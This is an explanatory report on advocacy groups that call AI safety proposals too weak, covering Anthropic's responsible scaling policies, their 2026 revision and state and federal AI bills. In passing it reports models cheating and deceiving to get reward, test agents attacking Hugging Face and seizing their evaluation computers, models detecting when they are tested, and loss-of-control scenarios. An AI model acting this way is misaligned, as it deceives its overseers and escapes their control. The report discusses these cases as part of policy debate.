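# Advocacy groups that call AI safety policy proposals too weak

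## Which groups say AI safety proposals are too weak?

Since 2023, AI companies, legislators and nonprofit groups have proposed many measures against catastrophes caused by AI. Others who share their fear have replied that these measures would not prevent one. For example, on 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines legislation to slow the development of the most advanced AI and rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". The progressive news site Common Dreams reported that within a day, researchers at AI safety nonprofits had called the plan inadequate, and that Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had replied that Congress must ban any AI too powerful for humans to control.

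### The danger and the basic terms

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. It groups the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects such as lost jobs. The dispute over whether safety proposals are too weak mostly concerns extreme cases of malicious use and malfunction.

Catastrophic misuse means that a person uses AI to do harm on a very large scale, for instance by building a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices real help with such weapons.

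Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop it. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) describes one way this could happen. Training rewards models for high scores, and models increasingly cheat and deceive people to get them. When developers penalize the cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly. In 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) when the agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and took over the computers running their evaluation. Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and used to head safety at the US government's AI testing agency, thinks there would be about a 50% chance of an AI takeover if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. This is his own judgment, and nobody has a way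 to measure the probability.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the few companies that train them. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Some activists aim their demands at an earlier stage, artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI more capable than any single person.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the use of AI models to build better AI models. It ranges from help with coding to research that AI does entirely by itself. Critics worry most about fully automated research, because each model could then speed up the making of its successor while humans understood less and less of the process. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei believes models cannot yet build their successors unaided but could soon. METR, a nonprofit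 that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to the same report.

### From voluntary promises to a permanent ban

Proposals to address these dangers differ in what they require companies to do and in who makes the final decision on whether work continues. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Measure | What it obliges a company to do | Who decides whether work goes on |
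|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | Keep its own published promises, which it can rewrite | The company |
| Disclosure | Publish its safety plans and report serious incidents | The company, under public scrutiny |
| Outside audit | Let independent experts examine its models and safeguards | The company, after the experts report |
| Government power to block | Submit models for testing and hold back any that the government rejects | An agency or court, one model at a time |
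| Pacing | Keep gains in capability below a set speed, for example by waiting before a new model helps to build the next | Lawmakers, through a limit on all frontier models |
| Moratorium | Stop frontier development, for a fixed time or indefinitely | Whoever has authority to lift the halt |
| Permanent ban | Never build the prohibited kind of system | Nobody, unless lawmakers repeal the ban |

Company practice still falls largely in the first row. Bengio and colleagues found that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, while only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices into law. On 29 September 2026, the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. No new law had followed by the end of November, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article.

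Actual proposals often don't match any single row of the table. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework under which CAISI, the US government's AI testing agency, must evaluate each frontier model before release. But CAISI could not stop the release, and a company could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. The strength of the rule would depend on whether CAISI could hire enough testers to keep up with about five frontier companies. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) describes a stronger proposal that Amodei made in June 2026, which includes mandatory tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

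Pacing is a newer idea. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies should slow their capability gains so that work on preventing risks could keep up. How much this would demand of companies depends on the specific numbers. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself, which a company would surely find easier to accept than a government veto, even though the table places pacing below the veto. A strict pacing rule, however, would bind every frontier company, including those whose models had passed every test.

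*It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) argues that the law should cover research, development and testing, as well as release. It points out that the AI models behind the summer's cyberattacks, on Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States, had not yet been released to the public, so a test required only before release would have come too late.

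### Groups that want a halt or a ban

Prohibition advocates want governments to halt frontier AI development or outlaw superintelligence. Five organizations do most of this advocacy, using very different methods.

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, put a job on hold to start PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, its first action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. PauseAI (2024) asks every UN member state to sign a treaty. An international agency, similar to the one that inspects nuclear programs, would approve large training runs, and no company could train a general system more powerful than GPT-4 unless it could guarantee the system's safety. GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and every leading model of 2026 is far more powerful.

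The group's current leaders put less weight on the details of the treaty. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes call the pause a tool and say they would back a better one. They see their main job as organizing voters. A member of the European Parliament told them that she agreed with them but could not act without public support. PauseAI now has a presence in more than 15 countries, though the London protest its leaders call the largest ever on AI safety drew only 300 people. The British branch has also lobbied politicians directly, and *One year of PauseAI UK* credits it with an open letter that 63 of them signed. PauseAI US is a separate organization with its own leadership.

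Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024. PauseAI says they did so because its leaders would not let them take illegal direct action. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reports that Stop AI members blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in February 2025, which led to three arrests, and that Reichstadter went on hunger strike that September. Stop AI asks governments to ban AGI permanently and to destroy every existing general-purpose model at or above the level of GPT-4. PauseAI sets its initial limit at about the same level, but would let companies exceed it once they could show that a system was safe.

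Stop AI plans to bring 3.5% of the population into peaceful protest, a threshold it takes from research on movements that overthrew governments. That research provides no direct evidence that the same figure would apply to banning a technology. The group is officially nonviolent. Transformer reported that in November 2025, after a senior member allegedly renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague, Stop AI condemned the member's actions and warned the authorities and AI companies.

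ControlAI campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence through advertising and private meetings with legislators, and it holds no demonstrations. It started in 2023 as an offshoot of Conjecture, an AI startup run by Connor Leahy. Transformer calls it the most professionalized of the activist groups. It hired a blimp to fly over the first international AI Safety Summit in 2023, and it has since persuaded members of both houses of the British Parliament to sign a statement on the risk of extinction.

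The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is much older. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 under another name, and for most of its history its staff did technical research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. They now doubt that anyone will solve that problem before superintelligence arrives. Abecassis, who works on MIRI's technical governance team, says the institute demands an immediate and decisive halt to advances in general AI capabilities. MIRI makes its case in books, technical reports and a draft international agreement. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher of MIRI said the agreement has to be global because superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere. Scher added that some rival plans, in which American companies race ahead of China, would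 leave only a couple of months to solve all the safety problems.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank founded in 2014, works through open letters and policy staff in the United States and Europe. In March 2023 it published a letter asking for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which gave PauseAI its central idea. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. FLI also welcomes much smaller steps. That same month, in *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation* (Kleinman, 2025), the head of FLI's US policy work called California's SB 53 a landmark but added that more work remained. The law makes large AI developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

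### Groups that want stronger regulation

Reform critics accept that companies will keep developing frontier AI under regulation, but they object to particular rules that are too weak to do what their backers promise.

Of these groups, Encode has the most experience passing state bills. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020 as a youth organization, and it co-sponsored the bill that became SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation, founded after the release of ChatGPT and led by former congressman Brad Carson, lobbies mainly in Washington for federal safeguards. Republican strategist Brendan Steinhauser launched the newer Alliance for Secure AI in 2025 to press for safeguards on advanced AI, largely through advertising and the media.

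The Institute for Law & AI, or LawAI, is more a research institute than a campaign group. It began in 2020 as the Legal Priorities Project, and its lawyers publish analyses of what existing and proposed laws would require. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* is a good example of how critics argue for reforming a law. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of frontier models to report serious incidents, but the scope of that duty depends on one definition. OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and it has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian health portal in June. LawAI suggests that uncertainty about the duty's scope may be part of the reason. It would keep the law, but wants regulators to read the duty more broadly and give companies stronger incentives to report voluntarily.

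### Two meanings of "not enough"

The replies to Amodei's November essay contain both kinds of criticism. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the nonprofit CivAI, told TechCrunch that the plan would let the industry get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement and that its waiting periods were "too fast". Stricter limits could meet that objection. Charlie Bullock, LawAI's senior policy director, agreed with many of Amodei's proposals but did not believe that Anthropic would lobby for them. He suggested writing the strong federal bill that the essay describes and seeing whether the company supports it, which suggests that he thinks the bill is worth having.

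Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, raised a more basic problem. According to Common Dreams, they argue that scientists and regulators do not know how to reliably determine what dangers a model may pose in future. They say a regulator who judges models one at a time will therefore approve some dangerous ones, and companies will carry on as before with official approval. If this is right, more auditors and longer tests would not help much, because auditors lack a method that works.

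There is evidence for part of this. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release. This seems a strong reason not to rely on pre-release tests alone. It does not settle whether better tests, combined with security, monitoring and limits on speed, could reduce the risk enough. Amodei thinks careful developers can make the risks "very small", and reform critics think strong rules are at least worth trying. Prohibition advocates expect nobody will be able to tell in time whether the safeguards have worked.

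Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, uses a driving analogy to argue for prohibition. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines a car moving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Slowing to 50 does not make the driver safe, because the edge could be anywhere, and Häggström concluded from the November essay that Amodei was offering to slow only to 85. The analogy works only if the edge is close and the driver cannot see it, which Amodei disputes. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal who recently founded the campaign group Evitable, reached the same conclusion as Häggström. Krueger told The Indian Express that "regulation is not enough" and called for an immediate, indefinite and international moratorium.

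Prohibition advocates disagree about when a halt should end. Stop AI argues that no experiment could prove that an AGI will stay safe forever, so nobody should build one. PauseAI would allow development to resume once researchers know how to keep such systems safe and under democratic control, though it concedes that they may never find out. A bill that Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in September 2026 combines the two positions. It would permanently ban superintelligence, create a federal department for AI, and pause other advanced development until federal rules are in place (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The bill defines superintelligence more broadly than usual. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, the ban would cover AI that exceeds human abilities in most functions,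 or that could threaten humanity.

The two labels fit arguments better than they fit organizations. PauseAI US campaigns for both a global treaty and state and federal safeguards, and FLI has praised SB 53 while also calling for a prohibition. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the safety standard that Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate", yet strongly agrees with Amodei that states should stay free to pass tougher laws. A group's methods are also a poor guide to which label fits. Da Rui and Fournes class ControlAI and MIRI as "reformers" because they brief politicians and draft policy, but both groups ask for prohibition.

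People who think the fear of extinction is mistaken object to all of these groups on different grounds. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) blames fear of superintelligence for decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands, and President Trump has called an AI takeover a "hoax". David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objects to Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the industry they are supposed to restrain. He argues that large companies could afford to comply and startups could not. Westover and Sheffield also warn of regulatory capture, but because they think large companies would find the rules too easy to satisfy.

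## Why did some advocates reject companies' responsible scaling policies?

The first big argument over half-measures was about responsible scaling policies (RSPs), in which AI companies set their own rules for how capable their models may become before they must add stronger safeguards. In 2023 the central feature of these policies was a conditional pause, a promise to stop if a specified danger sign appeared before the safeguards were ready. Supporters thought companies and governments might accept such a pause. Critics replied that the policies put no limit on the total risk and that companies could rewrite them at will. Some also thought the policies served to make a real moratorium look unreasonable.

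### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy (RSP) in September 2023, building on an idea from Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, the nonprofit now called METR. The policy covered only catastrophes that a model directly causes, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (Anthropic, 2023).

The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on laboratory biosafety levels for dangerous germs. A chess program belonged at ASL-1. Anthropic put Claude 2, its leading model at the time, at ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but was too unreliable to help anyone much. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs of an ability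 to copy itself and survive without human help.

Each level came with two sets of safeguards. The first covered security, and Anthropic had to have it ready before training a model at that level. Anyone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, could cheaply remove its safety training. At ASL-3, terrorists and criminal groups had to be unlikely to succeed at stealing the weights, and even a hostile state had to face significant expense. The second set covered use of the model, inside or outside the company. It required that world-class experts fail to get help with causing a catastrophe from the model after dozens of hours of trying on each dangerous subject.

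Nobody can say in advance at what point in training a model will become dangerous, so it was hard to decide when to test. Anthropic measured progress in "effective compute", roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had never improved. It promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. It also aimed to design tests that would trigger while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. If a model barely avoided triggering one test, its effective compute would grow at most fourfold before the next, so it should still be a factor of 1.5 below that level. This safety margin depends on the company being able to estimate where the dangerous level is.

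If a model triggered a test and the next level's security measures were ready, Anthropic could apply them and continue training. Otherwise it had to stop training and investigate. If the test proved too cautious, Anthropic could resume after writing a better one and amending the policy. If the danger was real, it had to define the next level and put its security measures in place before resuming. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

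Anthropic's policy had some gaps. The company had not yet defined ASL-4 and promised only to do so before training an ASL-3 model. A participant in the dialogue *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* called the policy an "IOU on the most important questions". The board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel with no financial stake in the company. In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing toward catastrophe, Anthropic could loosen the restrictions substantially in consultation with governments.

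### The case for conditional pauses

In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Evan Hubinger defended the policies. He was a researcher at Anthropic who had helped draft its policy, and he had earlier spent three years at MIRI. He argued that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some condition in mind for ending it, so advocates should name that condition and get it written into RSPs. He thought companies would agree to this more readily than to an immediate halt, since people give up possible future profits more easily than present ones. Even those who doubted that AI would ever become dangerous could sign, because the policy would never restrict them if they were right.

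Hubinger then described how this could end in binding law. Most companies would adopt RSPs, and governments would impose similar rules on the rest. By the time models might be able to seize power, researchers would have learned to inspect a model's inner workings well enough to rule out deception. Governments would make that inspection mandatory, and a company that couldn't pass would have to stop scaling until it could. Hubinger called this one story of success and said he did not expect it to happen by default. The scenario relied on factual claims, including that careful engineers could already reliably test what a model is able to do, even though nobody could yet test what it would choose to do.

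Christiano (2023) was more guarded. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, he estimated that very good RSPs, well implemented, might cut the risk by a factor of ten. He accepted that this would still leave a lot of risk, and that a private company imposing a 1% chance of extinction could hardly call itself "responsible". He wrote that a lasting global pause that also covered chip production would be safer, but that governments seemed unlikely to agree to one without much clearer evidence of danger. A pause in the West alone might push development into laxer countries and let hardware accumulate, which would make later development faster. He expected RSPs to make regulation more likely, and said he would have had serious reservations about them otherwise. He did not consider them a substitute for regulation.

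Holden Karnofsky, then at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, wrote in *We're not ready* (2023) that if it were up to him, the world would pause AI development immediately. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if companies built sufficiently advanced AI soon and on something like the current course. But he said most people did not share his view. Some thought the danger was remote, some thought researchers would solve the problems in time, and others cared more about staying ahead of rival countries. He argued that all of them could accept that certain findings would justify a pause, and he thought this agreement would be valuable in itself.

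Karnofsky also saw that governments might treat RSPs as sufficient and do nothing more, but he judged the risk worth taking. He reasoned that if political support for regulation was strong, regulation would start from companies' promises as a minimum, and if support was weak, the industry's own standards would at least include conditional pauses. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. So two of the three leading defenders had ties to the company whose policy they were defending, which is a reason to check their predictions carefully but doesn't make their arguments wrong.

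### The case against them

The most detailed criticism came from Simeon Campos, who had been working on AI standards in European and international bodies. *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (Campos, 2023) compared RSPs with how other dangerous industries manage risk. A nuclear regulator first decides how much risk is tolerable. In the United States, a reactor design must have a theoretical core damage rate of at most once in 10,000 years. The designers then look systematically for what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how severe each problem would be, and add protections until the total risk falls below the limit.

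Anthropic had skipped the first step, which was to state how much risk it would tolerate. Its policy described an ASL-3 model as "unlikely" to be able to survive on its own, but Campos pointed out that this could mean one chance in 10 or one in 1,000. After an accident, nobody could say whether the company had managed the risk badly or been unlucky. The thresholds had the same weakness. ARC Evals gave the example of a model that would let most people with a life sciences degree match specialists at developing a bioweapon. Campos asked why the line should be at "most", and whether it would be fine if only 10% of them could do it, questions that nobody could answer without a stated tolerance for risk.

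Campos responded to the objection that engineers understand reactors but nobody understands large AI models, so any risk estimate would be a guess. Campos said that nuclear engineers in the 1970s had also faced rare and poorly understood accidents, and that they became more careful by practicing estimation.

Campos informally polled forecasters and safety researchers he knew, who put the yearly chance of extinction from an ASL-3 system at several percent, and as high as 5%. Such a poll can't establish the actual risk, but Anthropic had published nothing to compare it with. The think tank IAPS also put verifiable risk thresholds among its top recommendations in *Responsible Scaling*, which compared Anthropic's policy with British government guidance.

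Campos objected most strongly to what he called the "white knight clause". ARC Evals had suggested that a company could sometimes keep scaling if less careful rivals posed an unacceptable danger, provided it admitted that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic's emergency provision was a weaker version of this. Campos thought such a clause would destroy the commitment, because every company believes it is more responsible than its rivals.

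Some advocates also objected to how companies used the policies in public debate. On 6 October 2023, in The Logan Bartlett Show's *Dario Amodei’s (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030* (2023), Amodei described building as fast as possible and pausing outright as opposite extremes. He had some sympathy for both, but said of the pause that "that extreme position doesn't make much sense to me either". Leahy and Alfour (2023), in an essay on candor, charged that this framing made moratorium advocates look like a fringe, and said that companies racing to build AGI used it against them. The charge fits Amodei's remark better than the views of other defenders, since Karnofsky and Christiano had both written that a well-enforced global pause would be safer. Amodei (2023), in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, called RSPs a prototype for regulation, so he did not present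 them as final.

Much of the dispute was about whether governments would have enough time to improve on RSPs. A defender who replied to Campos agreed that existing RSPs were insufficient, but expected AI's growing economic impact to give governments many chances to improve on them. Campos expected too few chances before the danger became serious. He also predicted that companies would not adopt ambitious policies unless governments forced them to, that they would lobby for a weak version, and that politicians would accept it because they could not tell the difference.

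### What the first two years showed

The defenders were right that other companies would follow. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, according to Anthropic (2026), and California, New York and the European Union later began to require frontier developers to publish such frameworks. These requirements partly support the view that voluntary policies lead to law. But a duty to publish a framework is much weaker than the mandatory stopping points Hubinger had described, and nobody knows what legislators would have done if RSPs had never existed.

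The policy also changed Anthropic's behavior. To meet the ASL-3 standard, the company built classifiers, separate programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says he believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same resistance to misuse without something very much like the RSP, because many teams with other priorities had to cooperate. He joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on the policy, so this is an insider's account, though a specific one. He was less sure that the effort had been worthwhile.

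The testing went less well. In a review of its first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one area it had not designed the tests to provide the sixfold margin, because it could not confidently predict such margins with its methods. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which is plausible for the models of 2024. The last lapse matters more for the future, because the margin was supposed to make a pause come early enough.

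Anthropic also relaxed some of its requirements. In October 2024 it decided that the early signs of autonomy it had listed would prompt further study instead of triggering ASL-3 safeguards. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3 protections, it amended the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky considers protection against such insiders unrealistic in the time available. He may be right, but Campos's objection applies here too. Because Anthropic had never said how much risk was acceptable, outsiders could not judge whether the easier standard was still good enough.

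By early 2025, a commenter on Hubinger's post thought RSPs could be "pauses done right" only if governments enforced them, and no longer thought that was likely to happen in time. The commenter noted that Anthropic had still not set out its ASL-4 requirements. Anthropic added some higher capability thresholds that March, but in February 2026 it still described its higher safety levels as largely undefined.

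### The revision of February 2026

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 replaced that commitment when it took effect on 24 February 2026. The table compares Version 3.0 with the original.

| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
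|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Anthropic pauses training or delays release | Anthropic promises to delay only in two competitive situations |
| Rivals' behavior | Matters only in an extreme emergency | Determines whether the promise to delay applies |
| Safeguards for more capable models | Required measures for each level, with higher levels to be defined later | A strong argument that the risk is contained, recommended for the whole industry |
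| Public reporting | Test results after release, where possible | Risk Reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

The two situations appear in an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Both concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

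Version 3 does not commit Anthropic to a delay in the case that worries critics most, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic must instead explain in a Risk Report why the benefits justify the risks, and if the argument depends heavily on the danger that rivals already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it. Version 2 had already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold first without equivalent protection. Under version 3, Anthropic can be the first to cross. It clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but this does not require it to pause.

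Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, test results were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can't show that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. It supported a laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still unclear. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are released before the trials finish. These unclear results and delays contradict Hubinger's claim that developers could test capabilities reliably, at least for the biological abilities that mattered most to the policy.

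The second reason was that governments had moved slowly and were prioritizing competitiveness and growth. The third was that a company might be unable to meet the higher standards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. In the policy, Anthropic added that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

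Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it more enthusiastically than the company did. He said a voluntary pause without regulation behind it had never been a core goal of RSPs. The goals, he said, were to push companies to work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that could later become law, and to build agreement about the risks. He thought rigid commitments could distort that work. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to have the required security ready by then without a pause that might last for years. Employees had to choose between pursuing plans unlikely to succeed and hoping models would not cross the thresholds that soon, and he felt this put pressure on their risk assessments.

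This is a serious argument against the old policy, but it also supports much of the critics' case. The conditional pause was meant for exactly the situation Karnofsky describes, in which capabilities are about to advance beyond safeguards. In 2023 he argued that including conditional pauses in industry standards would be a major benefit if political support for regulation was weak. Support turned out to be weak, and Anthropic then gave up its general promise to pause.

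Critics called the revision a broken promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In 2023 Hubinger had told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". After the revision, he said he had meant only that the policy stated clear lines, not that those lines would never move. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and agreed that Anthropic should drop it, but he wanted the company held accountable for making promises that people relied on.

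Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy, and it announced the change before any model had forced it to decide whether to pause. Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. That impression was natural, since Anthropic's 2023 statement *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also describes the original as a commitment to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready. Anthropic seems to have followed its amendment rules but withdrawn most of the promise. Its reasoning about less careful rivals is close to what Campos warned about in 2023, which is probably the critics' most successful prediction. Anthropic has since called for legislation that would also bind its competitors.

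### How well companies keep voluntary commitments

Two studies looked beyond Anthropic to the wider industry. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded 16 companies that had made safety promises to the Biden administration. They turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was just over 50%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

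These scores measure disclosure, so a company with excellent security that said nothing about it would also get a zero, which makes the scores limited evidence of actual conduct. The result still damages the case for voluntary promises, because the public cannot rely on a commitment that nobody outside the company can check. Weight security was also the safeguard that Anthropic's 2023 policy required before training could continue past ASL-2.

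*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice from all twelve frameworks would have scored only 52%. Nearly all the companies failed to state a numerical tolerance for risk, to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, or to search systematically for unknown dangers.

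Campos co-wrote the study, and its criteria reflect the approach he recommended in 2023, so it does not independently test whether that approach is right. A low score also cannot show that a company's models are dangerous, because the study graded documents, not behavior. The study does show that two years of revisions across the industry had not addressed his main objections, even before Anthropic weakened its promise to pause.

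## What did critics find missing from state and federal AI safety bills?

Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause strengthened the case for putting such promises into law. By December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on frontier AI, but Congress had not. The state laws mainly require companies to disclose how they handle catastrophic risk. Critics found the same gaps in these laws and in the bills before Congress. Some gave no outsider the power to stop a dangerous model, while others let an official do so only when disaster was close. Many rules applied only after a model's release, so they didn't cover training or use inside the company. Companies also usually decided for themselves whether a risk was acceptable. Critics of the federal bills also objected that a weak national law could override stronger state ones.

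### How state laws came to rely on disclosure

California's SB 1047 would have required more of companies than any state frontier AI law passed since. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and Encode was among its co-sponsors. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ calculations. Before training began, a developer would have needed a written safety plan, protection against theft of the model and a way to shut it down completely. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of at least $500 million in damage.

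Legislators softened the bill in August 2024, partly in response to Anthropic. They dropped a planned state agency for frontier models, replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care", and limited the state's power to seek penalties before a company had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. Anthropic then decided that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because it covered only the largest models. He wrote that this could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialized models might prove just as dangerous. The veto left California without a frontier safety law for another year.

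Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, left out the ban on risky releases, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. Encode co-sponsored the bill and Anthropic endorsed it. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and risk assessment results, report major incidents to the state, and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. It also protects whistleblowers and lets the state penalize a company that breaks its own published commitments.

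Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called SB 53 a good first step but far from adequate as a model for federal law. Nobody routinely checks whether companies keep their commitments, so enforcement depends on press reports, employee tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The law also sets no minimum standard for the commitments. A company could announce that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risk, or drop a commitment by publishing a revised set. SB 53 would not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it found in a model already in use. Newsom said that the law "does a little, not enough".

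Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that Elon Musk's xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a minimal framework that describes its precautions only in general terms. The state has no realistic way to demand more. Bullock, who works at LawAI, still thinks light regulation was right for a state law.

New York came close to filling one of these gaps. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. ARI cited it as an example of the standards that SB 53 lacked. But Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53, without the release ban. According to Bullock, the two laws' transparency rules are now substantially identical. New York's financial regulator gained some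 power to write more detailed rules, but Bullock doubts that it could use that power on California software companies with much rigor.

Illinois added outside audits in 2026. Its law requires auditors to be competent and to follow generally accepted standards, but the AI companies choose and pay them. Bullock expects auditors to compete over who can cause their clients the least trouble, and he thinks Illinois lacks the staff and expertise to prevent this. He thinks any state, however well it drafted its law, would be worse than the federal government at running a technical audit program for out-of-state companies.

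### Why a prohibition group backed a partial bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in the fall of 2025. Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would have to give the Department of Energy essentially all information about it, including its training data and weights. The department would then test the model for dangers such as loss of control, use in weapons, and scheming, in which an AI system hides its aims from the people overseeing it. Within 360 days, the department would also have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of federal oversight. The options include licensing and even nationalization, to prevent or manage superintelligence.

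MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a review that gives its author's own views, calls the bill "a great first step" but says it "does not, by itself, prevent the premature development of artificial superintelligence". The bill requires no disclosure before a company starts training a model or using it internally, even though MIRI thinks a superintelligence could threaten everyone before either internal use or release. The bill also does not address superintelligence built abroad.

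The author supported the bill because it could teach officials to assess advanced AI, set a precedent in Congress for imposing costs on developers, and give American negotiators more credibility when asking other countries for limits. This position is sensible for a group that wants a ban, because a government that cannot examine advanced models would struggle to enforce one. But it assumes Congress would take further steps, which the bill does not guarantee.

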